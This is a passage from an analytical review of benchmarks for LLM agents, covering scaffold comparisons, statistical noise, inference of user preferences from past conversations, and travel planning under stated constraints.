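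Other tasks have wrong answers or unclear instructions. A Princeton page titled *Benchmark* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to the site's *Benchmark* page for the remaining 26, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, some keys included cancellations that the policy forbids, and some tasks asked for flights on dates that had passed. *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the highest accuracy by an agent is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones.

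Benchmark faults don't affect every scaffold equally. If the answer key requires cancelling a flight that the policy says the agent can't cancel, a scaffold with an accurate reviewer will fail the task, while one with a careless reviewer may pass. Errors by simulated customers can also affect some scaffolds more than others. Mishra and colleagues found that simulated customers usually strayed from their instructions late in a conversation, so a scaffold that adds turns gives them more chances to go wrong.

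Removing the bad tasks put function calling ahead of self-reflection on the airline tasks in Mishra and colleagues' comparison. It also widened IRMA's pass^5 lead over function calling from 10 to 16.1 points, according to the paper's main text, although the abstract gives the lead as 12.7.

They suggest that IRMA gained because it handles faulty tasks more robustly, but removing tasks that neither agent could complete could by itself widen the gap. On the airline tasks, IRMA originally led by 5 tasks out of 50, or 10 points. If 17 of the tasks were impossible for both agents, removing them would leave 33 and raise the lead to 5/33, or about 15 points, without any change in what either agent could do.

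A fair correction removes the same tasks for every scaffold, which Mishra and colleagues don't seem to have done. Researchers should also choose those tasks without looking at which scaffolds passed them.

### How much chance can explain

Even with sound tasks, a score from a single run is imprecise. Suppose an agent has a 45% chance of solving an airline task and attempts 50 of them once each. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from the true rate, is

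√(0.45 × 0.55 / 50) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

With a standard error of 7 points, a 95% interval around a score of 45% runs from about 31% to 59%. If two scaffolds' scores each have that standard error and the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 10 points and would have to reach nearly 20 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Many of the gains reported for scaffolds on the airline tasks are smaller than 10 points.

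A paired comparison gets more from the same data. Some tasks are easy for almost any agent and others are very hard, and this variation adds noise if the scores are treated as independent. When both scaffolds attempt the same tasks, researchers can look only at the tasks where the outcomes differ. If b tasks go from failure to success and c tasks go the other way, then for n tasks:

- The gain is (b − c) / n.
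- Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose the airline's agent solves 22 of 50 tasks without a reviewer and 27 with one, a gain of 10 percentage points. If the reviewer turned seven failures into successes and two successes into failures, the standard error is 5.8 points when the runs are paired by task and 10 points when they are not. Without pairing, the airline would need about three times as many tasks to get the same precision.

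Seven improvements and two losses are still not enough to show that the reviewer helped. If the reviewer made no difference, each of the nine changed outcomes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen 18% of the time. Even if five tasks improved and none got worse, which is the strongest evidence a 10-point gain on 50 tasks can give, the probability would be 6%, so no gain of that size from one run can pass the usual 5% test.

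Running each task several times reduces the effect of variation between runs, but 50 tasks still cover only some of the requests customers make. Five runs of each task also can't be treated as 250 separate tasks, because results on the same task tend to agree. It is better to average the runs for each task and then compare the two scaffolds task by task.

Cost often prevents researchers from repeating runs. Kapoor and colleagues relied on single runs for most of their results because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. They skipped one test of Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

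### How much comes from the model

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing scaffolds with ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or repairing software. Every combination started from the same files and was scored by the same code. Each scaffold kept its own prompts, tools and way of shortening long histories, so the results compare complete scaffolds and can't show which component caused the differences.

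The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100 for nine of the models, but 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. In the Goose scaffold, Qwen kept calling tools named `read` or `read_file`, which Goose didn't have. Other models used Goose's command line to open the same files. OpenCode, where Qwen did best, had a `read` tool.

The shares below are a standard split of the variation in the published average scores, and they estimate how much of it comes from each source.

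| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Particular pairings and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Without Qwen and Gemma | 31% | 28% | 41% |

Across all ten models, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of scaffold. But Qwen and Gemma, the two models that Yao and colleagues ran on their own machines, had by far the lowest averages. The other eight had similar averages, and among them the scaffold mattered almost as much as the model. The share of a score attributed to the scaffold therefore depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers included.

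Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order in their small test on retail tasks, where the scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variation and the model for 0.8%. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks. They use these figures only to rank the two factors, and even the ranking is doubtful, because if each outcome were an independent coin toss with the same odds, four scaffolds would still account for about 1.7% of the variation and three models for about 1.1%.

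Even when the gap between the best and worst scaffold is large, a developer may gain little by choosing carefully. Yao and colleagues picked the scaffold that worked best for each model on some tasks, then tested that choice on others. Compared with using one good scaffold for every model, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points. It changed the average score, which includes partial credit, by at most 0.14 points. Because the choice was tested on new tasks, this estimate is more reliable than the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which chance tends to widen.

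A developer's own scaffold wasn't always the best for its models. OpenAI's Codex ranked fifth or sixth of the seven scaffolds for all three GPT-5.6 models on the general tasks. It ranked first for two of the models on 26 tasks involving images and other media, though that is a small test.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

A strong model should need less help with planning or remembering rules, and Fan and colleagues' planning results fit this. Yao and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

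Part of this correlation comes from how they measured it. A model that does very badly in one scaffold gets both a lower average and a wider spread, as Qwen did. Ranking the models by their median score, which one bad scaffold affects much less, weakens the correlation to −0.60. With only ten models, that isn't significant at the 5% level.

The scaffold may also matter more when a task must be completed in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score of any model, and its average varied little across scaffolds, but the share of tasks it fully completed ranged from 23.0% to 32.1%. Seven equally good scaffolds could differ by around 7 points from chance alone, which weakens this evidence. GLM-5.3's range, from 22.3% to 35.8%, is harder to explain by chance.

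Kapoor and colleagues' airline leaderboard lists most models twice, once with a tool-calling scaffold made for τ-bench and once with a general-purpose scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 50%, a gap that chance could easily produce in single runs. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, scored 56% with tool calling and only 18% with the general-purpose scaffold, even though that run cost nearly twice as much.

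An agent that did nothing would have passed 19 of the 50 tasks, because they required no change to the database. In the general-purpose scaffold, o4-mini passed only 9, so it must have failed at least 10 of those 19 through wrong actions or technical errors. With tool calling, however, it scored 56%, which tied for the highest score on the leaderboard. A capable model may not need a scaffold's help with planning, but it can still fail badly when the scaffold's tools or call format don't suit it.

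## Following preferences found in earlier conversations

The agent has to infer from the Boston passenger's choices in March and April that they would want an aisle seat in June. τ-bench can't test this inference because its tasks include no earlier conversations. Chen and colleagues built APOLLO, a benchmark that can test it.

### How APOLLO tests a preference

APOLLO has 2,192 samples from 20 invented users. Each sample gives the agent a user profile, a record of past conversations and something new to act on. One past conversation reveals the relevant preference, and the others are about unrelated topics such as news or loan repayments. The records come in four lengths, from about 2,000 to 12,000 tokens. The 15 tools that count toward the score cover commuting, travel, entertainment and food.

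In one conversation, the assistant asks a user whether to book a standard or an IMAX hall for a film, and offers three ways to pay. The user answers that IMAX is sometimes fun but not worth the money, and picks a credit card because it gives a little back. Suppose this user later asks only for a ticket for tomorrow night. After searching for a film, the agent should make a call such as:

`book_movie_ticket(movie_id="991", hall_type="standard", payment_method="credit_card")`

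The search supplies the first argument, but only the old conversation supplies the other two.

This user revealed an implicit preference by choosing between options. Another user in APOLLO has the same tastes but explicitly says that they usually book the standard hall and like to pay by credit card. Some preferences also affect which tools the agent has to call. One user cycles unless it is raining or the destination is more than 2.5 km from home, so the agent must look up the distance and the weather before suggesting how to travel.

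On APOLLO, an answer counts as correct only if its calls match a reference sequence. GPT-4o's accuracy was 51.2%, while its F1 score, which gives partial credit, averaged 71%. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *UserToolBench* that a similar rule can reject other calls that suit the user equally well.

APOLLO also forbids the agent to ask the user questions, whereas the airline's agent could ask "aisle or window?" These scores therefore measure how well an agent does using the record alone.

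### Explicit and implicit preferences

The table gives accuracy with function calling, averaged over the four record lengths.

| Model | Explicit preferences | Implicit preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 63.1% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.4% | 19.7% |

Longer records made the task harder, but much less than implicit preferences did. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 8.5 points, from 56.8% with the shortest records to 48.3% with the longest. The gap between explicit and implicit preferences was 45 points.

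Reasoning improved Qwen3-8B's score by 15.6 points on explicit preferences but by only 4.8 on implicit ones. It also helped more with long records (11.2 points at 12,000 tokens) than with short ones (2.4 points at 2,000). Both results suggest that reasoning helps the model more with finding and applying something the user said than with interpreting a choice the user made.

There can also be too little evidence of an implicit preference to determine the right answer. The film-goer who said IMAX was sometimes fun might want it for a particular film. APOLLO treats one refusal as a lasting preference, though a cautious human assistant might not.

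In about half of the samples, the user doesn't ask the agent for anything. In one, a user texts her sibling that she is about to book a movie ticket, and the agent is supposed to act on that. GPT-4o was right 46.7% of the time on these samples and 55.6% on ordinary requests. I suspect many people would want the agent to check with them before buying the ticket, but the rules don't allow it to ask.

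Chen and colleagues read 50 failures from each of four models, using records of 8,000 tokens. The most common error overall was an invented preference, which accounted for 24 of GPT-4o's 50 failures. In another 17, the model ignored the user's preferences, said it had no information about them or asked for them. With samples this small, the difference could be due to chance. The ban on questions probably increases the number of invented preferences, because an agent that can't find the preferred payment method has little choice but to guess.

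The models also had trouble with recent conversations. In records of ten conversations, GPT-4o was right 54.2% of the time when the preference came up in the third conversation and 20.0% when it came up in the ninth. Chen and colleagues suggest that a late conversation competes with the new request for the model's attention. They don't give the number of samples at each position, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

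If the drop is real, it may help explain why Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell when a record contained several successive preferences on the same topic and the latest was the correct one. Accuracy fell from 31.0% to 18.0% without reasoning and from 45.6% to 26.5% with it.

### Reminders and self-criticism in conversation

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, had already found similar problems in chatbots that don't call tools. Their benchmark, PrefEval, pairs each of 1,000 preferences with a question whose usual answer would go against it. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. Each preference appears as a direct statement, as a choice between options, and as a passing remark in a longer conversation. Unrelated chats separate the preference from the question.

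The simplest remedy they tried was a one-sentence reminder for the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. The table shows how often a model judge found that three models' restaurant recommendations respected an explicit preference.

| Model | 10 turns later | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns later | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
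| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After 10 turns, Gemini could find and use the preference with the reminder but rarely did so without it. After 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude. It still helped o1-preview, an early reasoning model. This is a good sign for newer models, at least when the user has stated the preference outright.

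Zhao and colleagues also tested self-criticism, in which the model drafted an answer, checked whether it had followed the user's preference and then revised it. This improved written answers, though less than the reminder did. On a multiple-choice version of the test, it lowered accuracy for the Claude models and one Mistral model. When these models failed to find the preference, they tended to make one up during the revision and switch to a random option. This resembles the earlier finding that unaided review often replaces right answers with wrong ones.

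The prompts also changed how models failed. With no help, models mostly ignored the preference. With a reminder, self-criticism or worked examples, they ignored it less often but invented preferences more often.

### Four scaffolds on APOLLO

Chen and colleagues compared function calling with four other scaffolds. The table shows how much each one raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off.

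| Scaffold | What it adds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A sentence about considering earlier preferences | 1.5 on average |
| Retrieval | The three most relevant conversations, in place of the full record | A gain, but shown only in a chart |
| Memory | A list of preferences extracted from each conversation | 7.4 at 2,000 tokens, 13.3 at 8,000 |
| Reflexion | The failed answer and a second attempt | 7.6 on average |

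The reminder helped far less here than in PrefEval. Qwen3-8B had overlooked the user's preferences in 22% of the failures that Chen and colleagues read. If that share holds across the benchmark, correcting all of those failures would have added about 14 points, so most of them must have remained. The reminder may have made the model look for a preference and then invent one, as in PrefEval. An error count for each scaffold would show whether this happened.

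The memory scaffold has the model read each past conversation separately, with little else to distract it, and write down any preferences it finds. The list stays short as the record grows, which would explain why the gain was larger at 8,000 tokens than at 2,000. An airline could use this scaffold as it is, since it takes one extra model call per past conversation and doesn't require an answer key or a second attempt.

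The Reflexion result needs more careful interpretation. The scaffold's prompt contains the model's earlier answer, a statement that it failed, and a request to reflect on why and respond again, but no reason for the failure and no tool error. The paper's only standard of failure is a mismatch with the reference calls, so the scaffold apparently relies on the answer key, which an agent in deployment wouldn't have.

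If the scaffold retried only failed answers, a gain of 7.6 points means it corrected about 12% of them. Some of these corrections may just be better guesses, because the model can rule out its failed answer. Chen and colleagues didn't test a second attempt without reflection, so how much the reflection helped is unknown.

I therefore read the 7.6 points as an estimate of how well an agent recovers after a user says "that's wrong" without explaining why. The Boston passenger could say that, but only after finding seat 22B on the ticket. Memory is meant to get the seat right the first time, so its gain is more valuable to the airline even where the two numbers are similar.

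### Training on preferences

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on samples from 15 of the users and tested it on the other five. The model reasoned before each call and received a reward of 1 if its calls matched the reference and 0 otherwise. Its accuracy rose from 44.4% to 74.2% with records of 4,000 tokens, the length of all its training records, and reached 70.7% with records of 12,000 tokens.

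This gain is much larger than the gain from any of the scaffolds. But the test users had the same 15 tools as the training users, and the same process had generated their conversations. The model may have learned which arguments in APOLLO depend on preferences, such as the payment method and the type of hall, and how APOLLO's users tend to reveal those preferences. That would still be useful to a company with a fixed set of tools. A test with new tools would show whether the model had also become better at inferring preferences in general.

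### Inferring a preference from unrelated choices

A list of extracted preferences helps most when the past conversations mention the same kind of choice. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* also covers cases where they don't. Its benchmark, MPT, has 4,695 requests paired with 459 histories, which average 15 conversations each. If a user asks for a flight from London to Paris without giving a class, the history can support "economy" in three ways:

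- **Recall:** the user has booked economy several times.
- **Induction:** the user has booked economy once and has made other cheap choices.
- **Transfer:** the user has never chosen a flight class but has picked cheap restaurants, free attractions and compact cars.

The same paper proposes PRefine, a scaffold that keeps a short written hypothesis about the user and updates it after every conversation:

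1. A generator reads the current hypothesis, the latest conversation and its tool calls, and proposes a new hypothesis.
2. A verifier compares the proposal with the whole record so far. It asks whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, whether it is general enough to apply elsewhere, whether it could guide a choice, and whether it is consistent over time.
3. If the verifier rejects the proposal, a refiner rewrites it using the verifier's comments, up to five times.
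4. An accepted hypothesis replaces the old one, and the agent reads it with the next request in place of the full record.

In one example, a user searches for movies with a rating of 6. The verifier rejects "prefers moderately rated movies" as too specific and eventually accepts that the user settles for modest options. One search is weak evidence for this, but the user later rents a compact car and looks for a cheap restaurant and a one-star hotel, and the hypothesis becomes "budget-conscious". When the user asks for a flight, the agent chooses economy.

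The next table shows average scores for five models on requests that give no details, such as "Book a flight for my trip." The score is an F1 over the arguments, so it falls if the agent leaves out a needed argument, gets one wrong or adds one it shouldn't. The last two columns show how many tokens it takes to update the memory after a conversation and how many tokens the memory adds to each request.

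| Method | Recall | Induction | Transfer | Tokens per past conversation | Memory tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 | None | None |
| Retrieval | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 237 | 97 |
| Mem0 | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 | 9,424 | 121 |
| LangMem | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 | 2,776 | 260 |
| A-MEM | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 | 27,277 | 1,083 |
| PRefine | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 | 8,856 | 26 |

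Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM are existing memory systems that store facts, profiles or linked notes. PRefine did best in all three cases and was the only method to beat the full record on transfer, though its transfer score was only 32.3.

On MPT, retrieval did worse than using the full record, whereas on APOLLO it helped. Retrieval on MPT returned five single utterances instead of three whole conversations, and a search for text about flights is unlikely to find a mention of a cheap restaurant.

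### Why PRefine works

The verifier appears to be essential. In a test with three open models, the average score on requests without details was 29.7 with the full record and 21.5 with a generator alone. Adding five rounds of rewriting lowered the score to 13.4 without a verifier but raised it to 57.9 with one. A single round with the verifier reached 55.7.

The verifier isn't given the correct answer, so an airline could use it too. But it reads the whole record, while the generator reads only the latest conversation and the old hypothesis, so removing the verifier also removes most of the evidence. Giving the generator the whole record would show how much of the improvement comes from checking and how much from the extra evidence.

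Another result suggests finding the right preference doesn't fully explain PRefine's advantage. People compared its final hypotheses with the preferences the histories were meant to show, and 79 of the 459 hypotheses contradicted them. On requests from those 79 histories that left out details, agents still averaged 52.1, compared with 62.9 for the rest. Agents given the full record averaged 35.3 across all histories. The 79 histories may have had easier requests, but a wrong hypothesis should not put an agent so far ahead of one given the full record.

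Differences in the prompts could account for part of the lead. The prompt for the memory methods includes instructions to fill in an argument only when there is evidence for it, and not to invent values. The prompt for the full record has no such instructions, so the model may add arguments that lower its score. This wouldn't explain PRefine's lead over the other memory methods, which use the same prompt.

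That lead was smaller on seven tools absent from the histories, such as one for booking a campsite. For requests without details, PRefine scored 43.7 to LangMem's 41.0 with Qwen3-8B, and 66.7 to 66.0 with GPT-OSS-20B.

PRefine uses few tokens to answer a request but many to build its record. At 8,856 tokens per conversation, an average history of 15 conversations takes about 135,000 tokens to process. The figures for retrieval imply that the dialogue in such a history has only about 3,600 tokens. If all tokens cost the same, PRefine would start to save money after about 38 requests. The verifier also rereads the growing record after every conversation, so the number of tokens used per conversation rises over time.

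The verifier's bias toward general statements could be a problem for the Boston passenger. In another example from the paper, it rejects "prefers compact cars" because the statement is based on one conversation and repeats a single choice. After the March conversation, it might also reject "prefers aisle seats" and accept something like "values convenience", which is too general to help the agent choose a seat.

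### Counting past choices

When a user makes the same kind of choice often, the scaffold can use a count of past results to choose, instead of leaving the choice to the model. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) applies this to agents that choose among similar services, such as six coffee-ordering apps. A model first identifies the type of request. Ordinary code then selects the app with the best record for that user, and the model checks only whether the user has named a different one. The simplest version ranks apps by success rate, S/N, where N is the number of times the agent has chosen the app and S is the number of those times the user was satisfied.

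If the airline used this method for seats, the aisle would have a success rate of 2/2. The window would have a rate of 0 because nobody has tried it, so the agent would never offer a window seat. A second version avoids this by adding a bonus for options with little data. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries them.

Gan and colleagues report that their approach made fewer wrong choices than agents with a written memory. Their simulated users draw their favorite app from a distribution and tell the agent after every choice whether it was right. These conditions suit counting, but real passengers fly a few times a year and may never comment on their seat. An agent that relies on counting also can't infer that a user who picks a cheap restaurant would want an economy ticket.

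### Longer histories and current models

A preference can also depend on the situation. A user who lets an agent send work emails unchecked may still want to approve a message to family. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated four users over four months of work and private life. The agents had to learn how each user wanted to be helped, such as whether to act alone or ask for approval first. Three retrieval-based memory systems did no better than no memory. A memory kept in files improved the agents' choices, but the agents also applied preferences in situations where they didn't belong.

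Newer models haven't solved the problem. On *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests recommendations and agent tasks based on a user's history, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code scored highest, at 53.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% when it had the long history in its prompt and 53.2% when it searched the user's files through Codex, so the scaffold made almost no difference to its accuracy.

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is based on real people rather than invented ones. For four to six weeks, 42 participants logged their daily activities, and they also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers added synthetic events to the logs, then asked 54 models to predict the answers. The models averaged 34.8% with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full log. The best result from the log alone was 55.0%. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2%, but only when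 it was also given a description of the person and a vague summary of their survey answers.

These scores don't show how much better a model could do, because a month of logs may not contain the answer to every question. Zhang and colleagues chose not to test human readers, since a stranger can't know someone's preferences better than that person does. But a stranger's score would help show how much a reader can learn from the logs. If careful readers also got only about 55% right, a better memory would add little, and the agent would do better to ask the user.

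## Meeting limits that the user states

A user who writes "no more than $80" states the limit directly, so the agent doesn't have to infer a preference from old conversations. Agents still fail to meet such limits, because one booking affects which others are possible and some important facts only turn up during the search. A plan that breaks one limit may be useless even if it meets all the others. *WorldTravel*, a benchmark set on pages resembling real travel websites, describes how a single museum ticket or dinner reservation can affect everything after it.

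### A weekend trip with three limits

Suppose the Boston passenger later plans a weekend in Chicago with a dog. The passenger gives the agent a budget of $700 for the flights and room together, and asks for two nights, from Friday to Sunday, in a room that allows pets. The agent finds two round trips and three rooms.

| Option | Price | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Morning flight | $280 | None |
| Late-evening flight | $230 | None |
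| Lakeview room | $130 a night | Pets allowed, three-night minimum |
| Parkside room | $140 a night | No pets |
| Riverside room | $230 a night | Pets allowed |

The agent chooses the morning flight because it leaves $420 for the room, which looks like plenty. It then opens the room pages and learns that Lakeview requires three nights and Parkside doesn't take dogs. Riverside meets both conditions, but two nights there cost $460 and bring the total to $740.

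Each choice was acceptable by itself. The flight cost less than half the budget, and the room allowed pets and was available for two nights. Of the six possible combinations, only the late-evening flight with Riverside works, at $690. To find it, the agent has to go back and replace an acceptable flight.

### TravelPlanner in 2024

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TravelPlanner*, tested agents on 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agents had six search tools and about four million records. Each plan had to meet three types of constraint:

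- **Hard constraints** are limits in the request, such as a budget, a cuisine, a type of room or a rule about pets.
- **Commonsense constraints** are eight conditions that the user doesn't mention, such as not repeating a restaurant and respecting a room's minimum stay.
- **Environment constraints** come from the data, for example when no flight connects two cities on the chosen day.

The final pass rate counts only plans that meet every constraint. The researchers based each budget on the cost of a plan that a person had made, so at least one solution existed.

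GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test tasks when it gathered information with ReAct, and 4.4% when its prompt contained all the necessary information. In this easier setting, it met 80.6% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. Moderate error rates on individual constraints are enough to make most plans fail. If each constraint had an independent 80.6% chance of being met, only about 18% of plans (0.806⁸) would meet all eight.

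Xie and colleagues say budgets and minimum stays are especially difficult because the agent has to consider the whole trip. GPT-4-Turbo kept to the budget in 25% to 37% of its plans, depending on the difficulty of the request. But it followed room rules in only 32% to 44%, even though checking such a rule requires only one room's record, so interactions between limits can't explain all of the failures.

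The researchers compared scaffolds using the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, again with the information already in the prompt. Direct prompting passed 0.6% of the tasks, a prompt to reason step by step passed 0.4%, ReAct 0.7% and Reflexion 0.6%. These pass rates are too low to show which scaffold is best. Direct prompting always delivered a plan, while ReAct and Reflexion failed to deliver one for some tasks.

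An agent can write down a limit and still not follow it in its next action. In a Reflexion example with GPT-4-Turbo, the agent recognized that it had to reduce costs but then chose some expensive options.

### Letting a solver search for the plan

A constraint solver is a program that takes a set of variables and conditions, then either finds values that meet all the conditions or proves that none exist. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, used one to choose the flights and rooms. The language model only had to describe the problem:

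1. The model turns the request into a list of steps for setting up the variables and conditions.
2. It converts each step into Python code, which also retrieves the available flights, rooms and other options.
3. The solver searches for a combination that meets every condition.
4. The model turns the solution into a readable plan.

For the weekend trip, let f be the flight and r the room. The conditions are:

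- price(f) + 2 × price(r) ≤ 700
- pets_allowed(r) = true
- minimum_nights(r) ≤ 2

The solver considers f and r together, so it isn't stuck with the morning flight. It returns the late-evening flight and the Riverside room.

This method passed 93.9% of TravelPlanner's test tasks with Claude 3 Opus and 90.2% with GPT-4. The solver averaged 38 seconds on nearly all of the solved validation tasks, and about 1.3% of all tasks exceeded the 30-minute limit.

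The solver's guarantee covers only the conditions the model has written. If the model left out the pet rule, the solver could return the morning flight with Parkside, which would meet the coded conditions but break that rule. Mistral Large, a weaker model for this task, passed only 67.8% of the tests. However, it usually failed by delivering no plan, and 97% of the plans it delivered were correct. A traveler can deal with a missing plan more easily than with a booking that breaks a limit.

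Hao and colleagues also wrote worked examples, including code, for the benchmark's constraints and adjusted the prompts on training tasks. The direct-prompting baseline had no examples. But with one travel example and a short description of each new problem, GPT-4o and the solver also found the best answer in 89% of 100 non-travel cases, such as assigning tasks and planning warehouse routes. The scaffold without a solver found it in 1%.

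Real requests can be harder to turn into code. Shao (2026) reports in *ChinaTravel* that an agent combining a language model with symbolic methods met the constraints in 37.0% of requests written by people. That was ten times the rate for language models alone, but far below the TravelPlanner results.

### TravelPlanner in 2026

Newer agents can pass most TravelPlanner tasks without a formal solver. In *AutoRefine*, Qiu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.6-terra to compare their method with existing ones, including reasoning and reflection scaffolds. AutoRefine passed 80.56% of the tasks, while the strongest existing method passed 50.0%.

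AutoRefine compares failed attempts with successful ones and turns the differences into rules, procedures or separate helper agents. For example, the comparison showed that agents often chose a place to stay after checking only some of the options. The resulting helper lists every candidate, checks each one's house rules, capacity and minimum stay, and compares the cost of all remaining combinations. It can't report success after a partial search.

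AutoRefine keeps a new lesson only if it helps with the failures it came from and doesn't cause failures on tasks the agent already solved. Removing this test lowered the success rate by 16 points.

In *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a 6.67% improvement over the leading earlier methods on TravelPlanner. Their scaffold plans transport, rooms, meals and attractions separately, then checks limits that affect more than one part, such as the budget. For the weekend trip, it could record the morning flight and Riverside as a failed pair and request another flight or room. This lets the agent revise the $740 plan without considering every limit at every step.

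### Acceptable plans and the best plan

Many travelers want the cheapest suitable trip, not just one within their budget. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can meet a user's limits and find the best trip within them, using 281 trips to US national parks. A simulated user states some limits at the start, reveals others during the conversation and asks the agent to optimize something, such as price or the number of desired features.

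In one task, a traveler wants the cheapest four-day trip from New York to Yosemite. The trip must cost less than $1,500, and the hotel must be within 90 minutes of the airport. Later, the traveler adds a minimum hotel rating and asks for a flight with wifi. The database contains 1,800 plans that meet all the limits, and the cheapest costs $1,160.50. An agent that stops at the first acceptable plan could waste more than $300 without breaking any limit.

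The researchers checked every combination in the database to find the acceptable plans and rank them. Leading models met all the limits in about 70% to 90% of tasks, but only 20% to 60% of their plans were near the best available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a plan in the top 10% of acceptable plans in 57% of tasks, and in 66% when it could write and run code that called the search tools.

Code makes it easier to search many dates and compare all the results. Without code, Sonnet rarely made more than 30 different successful tool calls, and its results were worse when it did. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model had trouble using so much information. But harder tasks may require more calls, so this comparison alone can't show that extra searching confused the model. The improvement from running code is better evidence because the tasks were the same.

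Asking an agent to double-check its work had no clear benefit. Some simulated users questioned the agent's recommendations without identifying a mistake, while others trusted them. Claude Opus 4 found a plan in the top 5% in 44.1% of tasks with questioning users and 37.8% with trusting ones, and GPT-5 did so in 52.4% and 55.6%. The reported p-values imply that a difference would need to be about 15 percentage points to be significant for these models, so the test could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

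### Limits that code can check

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses travel tasks, and adds shopping tasks in which the agent has to fill a cart within a budget. The agent learns about some limits only through its tools. For example, an attraction may be closed on the planned day, or a flight may have only two seats left for a group of four. In the shopping tasks, a cart with a more expensive item can cost less overall because of a coupon.

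A language model converts each travel plan into a fixed format, and code then checks opening times, travel times, costs and the user's requests. A single error fails the plan, so a conversion error could make a correct plan fail. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort averaged 88.5% on the commonsense checks and met all the user's requirements in 83.3% of travel tasks, but only 35.0% of its plans were entirely correct.

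The same benchmark is a useful test of reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved completely, averaged over four runs.

| Model | Travel, reasoning off | Travel, reasoning on | Shopping, reasoning off | Shopping, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4 | 35.0 | 8.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 | 22.7 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 13.8 | 24.7 | 43.5 |
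| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 10.6 | 42.5 |

Reasoning made a large difference in most cases, though it didn't help Claude with shopping. On the travel tasks, Claude improved while making fewer tool calls (72.9 per task instead of 79.5), so its gain didn't come from searching more. GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per travel task at high effort, and some of its success may come from checking more facts.

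Zhang and colleagues also read 80 failed travel plans from Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on. The most common problem was failing to combine individual decisions into a consistent plan. The agent also often overlooked limits in tool results, such as the number of seats left.

More recent results suggest that stated limits are no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 533 solvable travel tasks, also scored by code. GPT-5.6 produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of them. It failed to meet travelers' unstated needs in 53.7% of the tasks that included such needs, while no other type of requirement had a failure rate above 13.3%. The benchmark defines these needs with a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveler, such as families or older people, so an agent could fail by making a reasonable choice that isn't on the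 list.

### When no option meets every limit

Now suppose the late-evening flight sells out, which leaves no plan that meets all three of the Boston passenger's limits. The agent could book the morning flight and relax any one of them:

- A budget $40 higher would pay for Riverside, at a total of $740.
- A third night would make Lakeview possible, at a total of $670 if the flight price stays the same.
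- Leaving the dog at home would make Parkside possible, at a total of $560.

A strong model can now recognize an impossible request fairly easily, but deciding what to change is harder. TREK includes 267 impossible tasks, and GPT-5.6 correctly identified the cause, such as a missing flight or a budget that was too low, in 97.0% of them.

A solver can list the limits that conflict. Hao and colleagues had a model use this list to suggest which limits simulated users could change. Most of these users refused to give up one thing, such as their budget or airline. The system found a workable plan in 78.6% of cases within ten rounds. Without the solver, it found one in 25.2%, but it had only one round, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts. Finding a workable plan also doesn't mean that the user gave up what mattered least to them.

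*AWARE-US* tests that choice with 122 impossible requests for cars. Each simulated buyer has a weight for every limit and a short description that reflects those weights. The agent asks about the buyer's limits and should then drop the least important one. The paper compares three ways of estimating importance. Local weighting scores each limit from the buyer's answer about it, global weighting scores all the limits after the whole conversation, and pairwise ranking compares limits two at a time.

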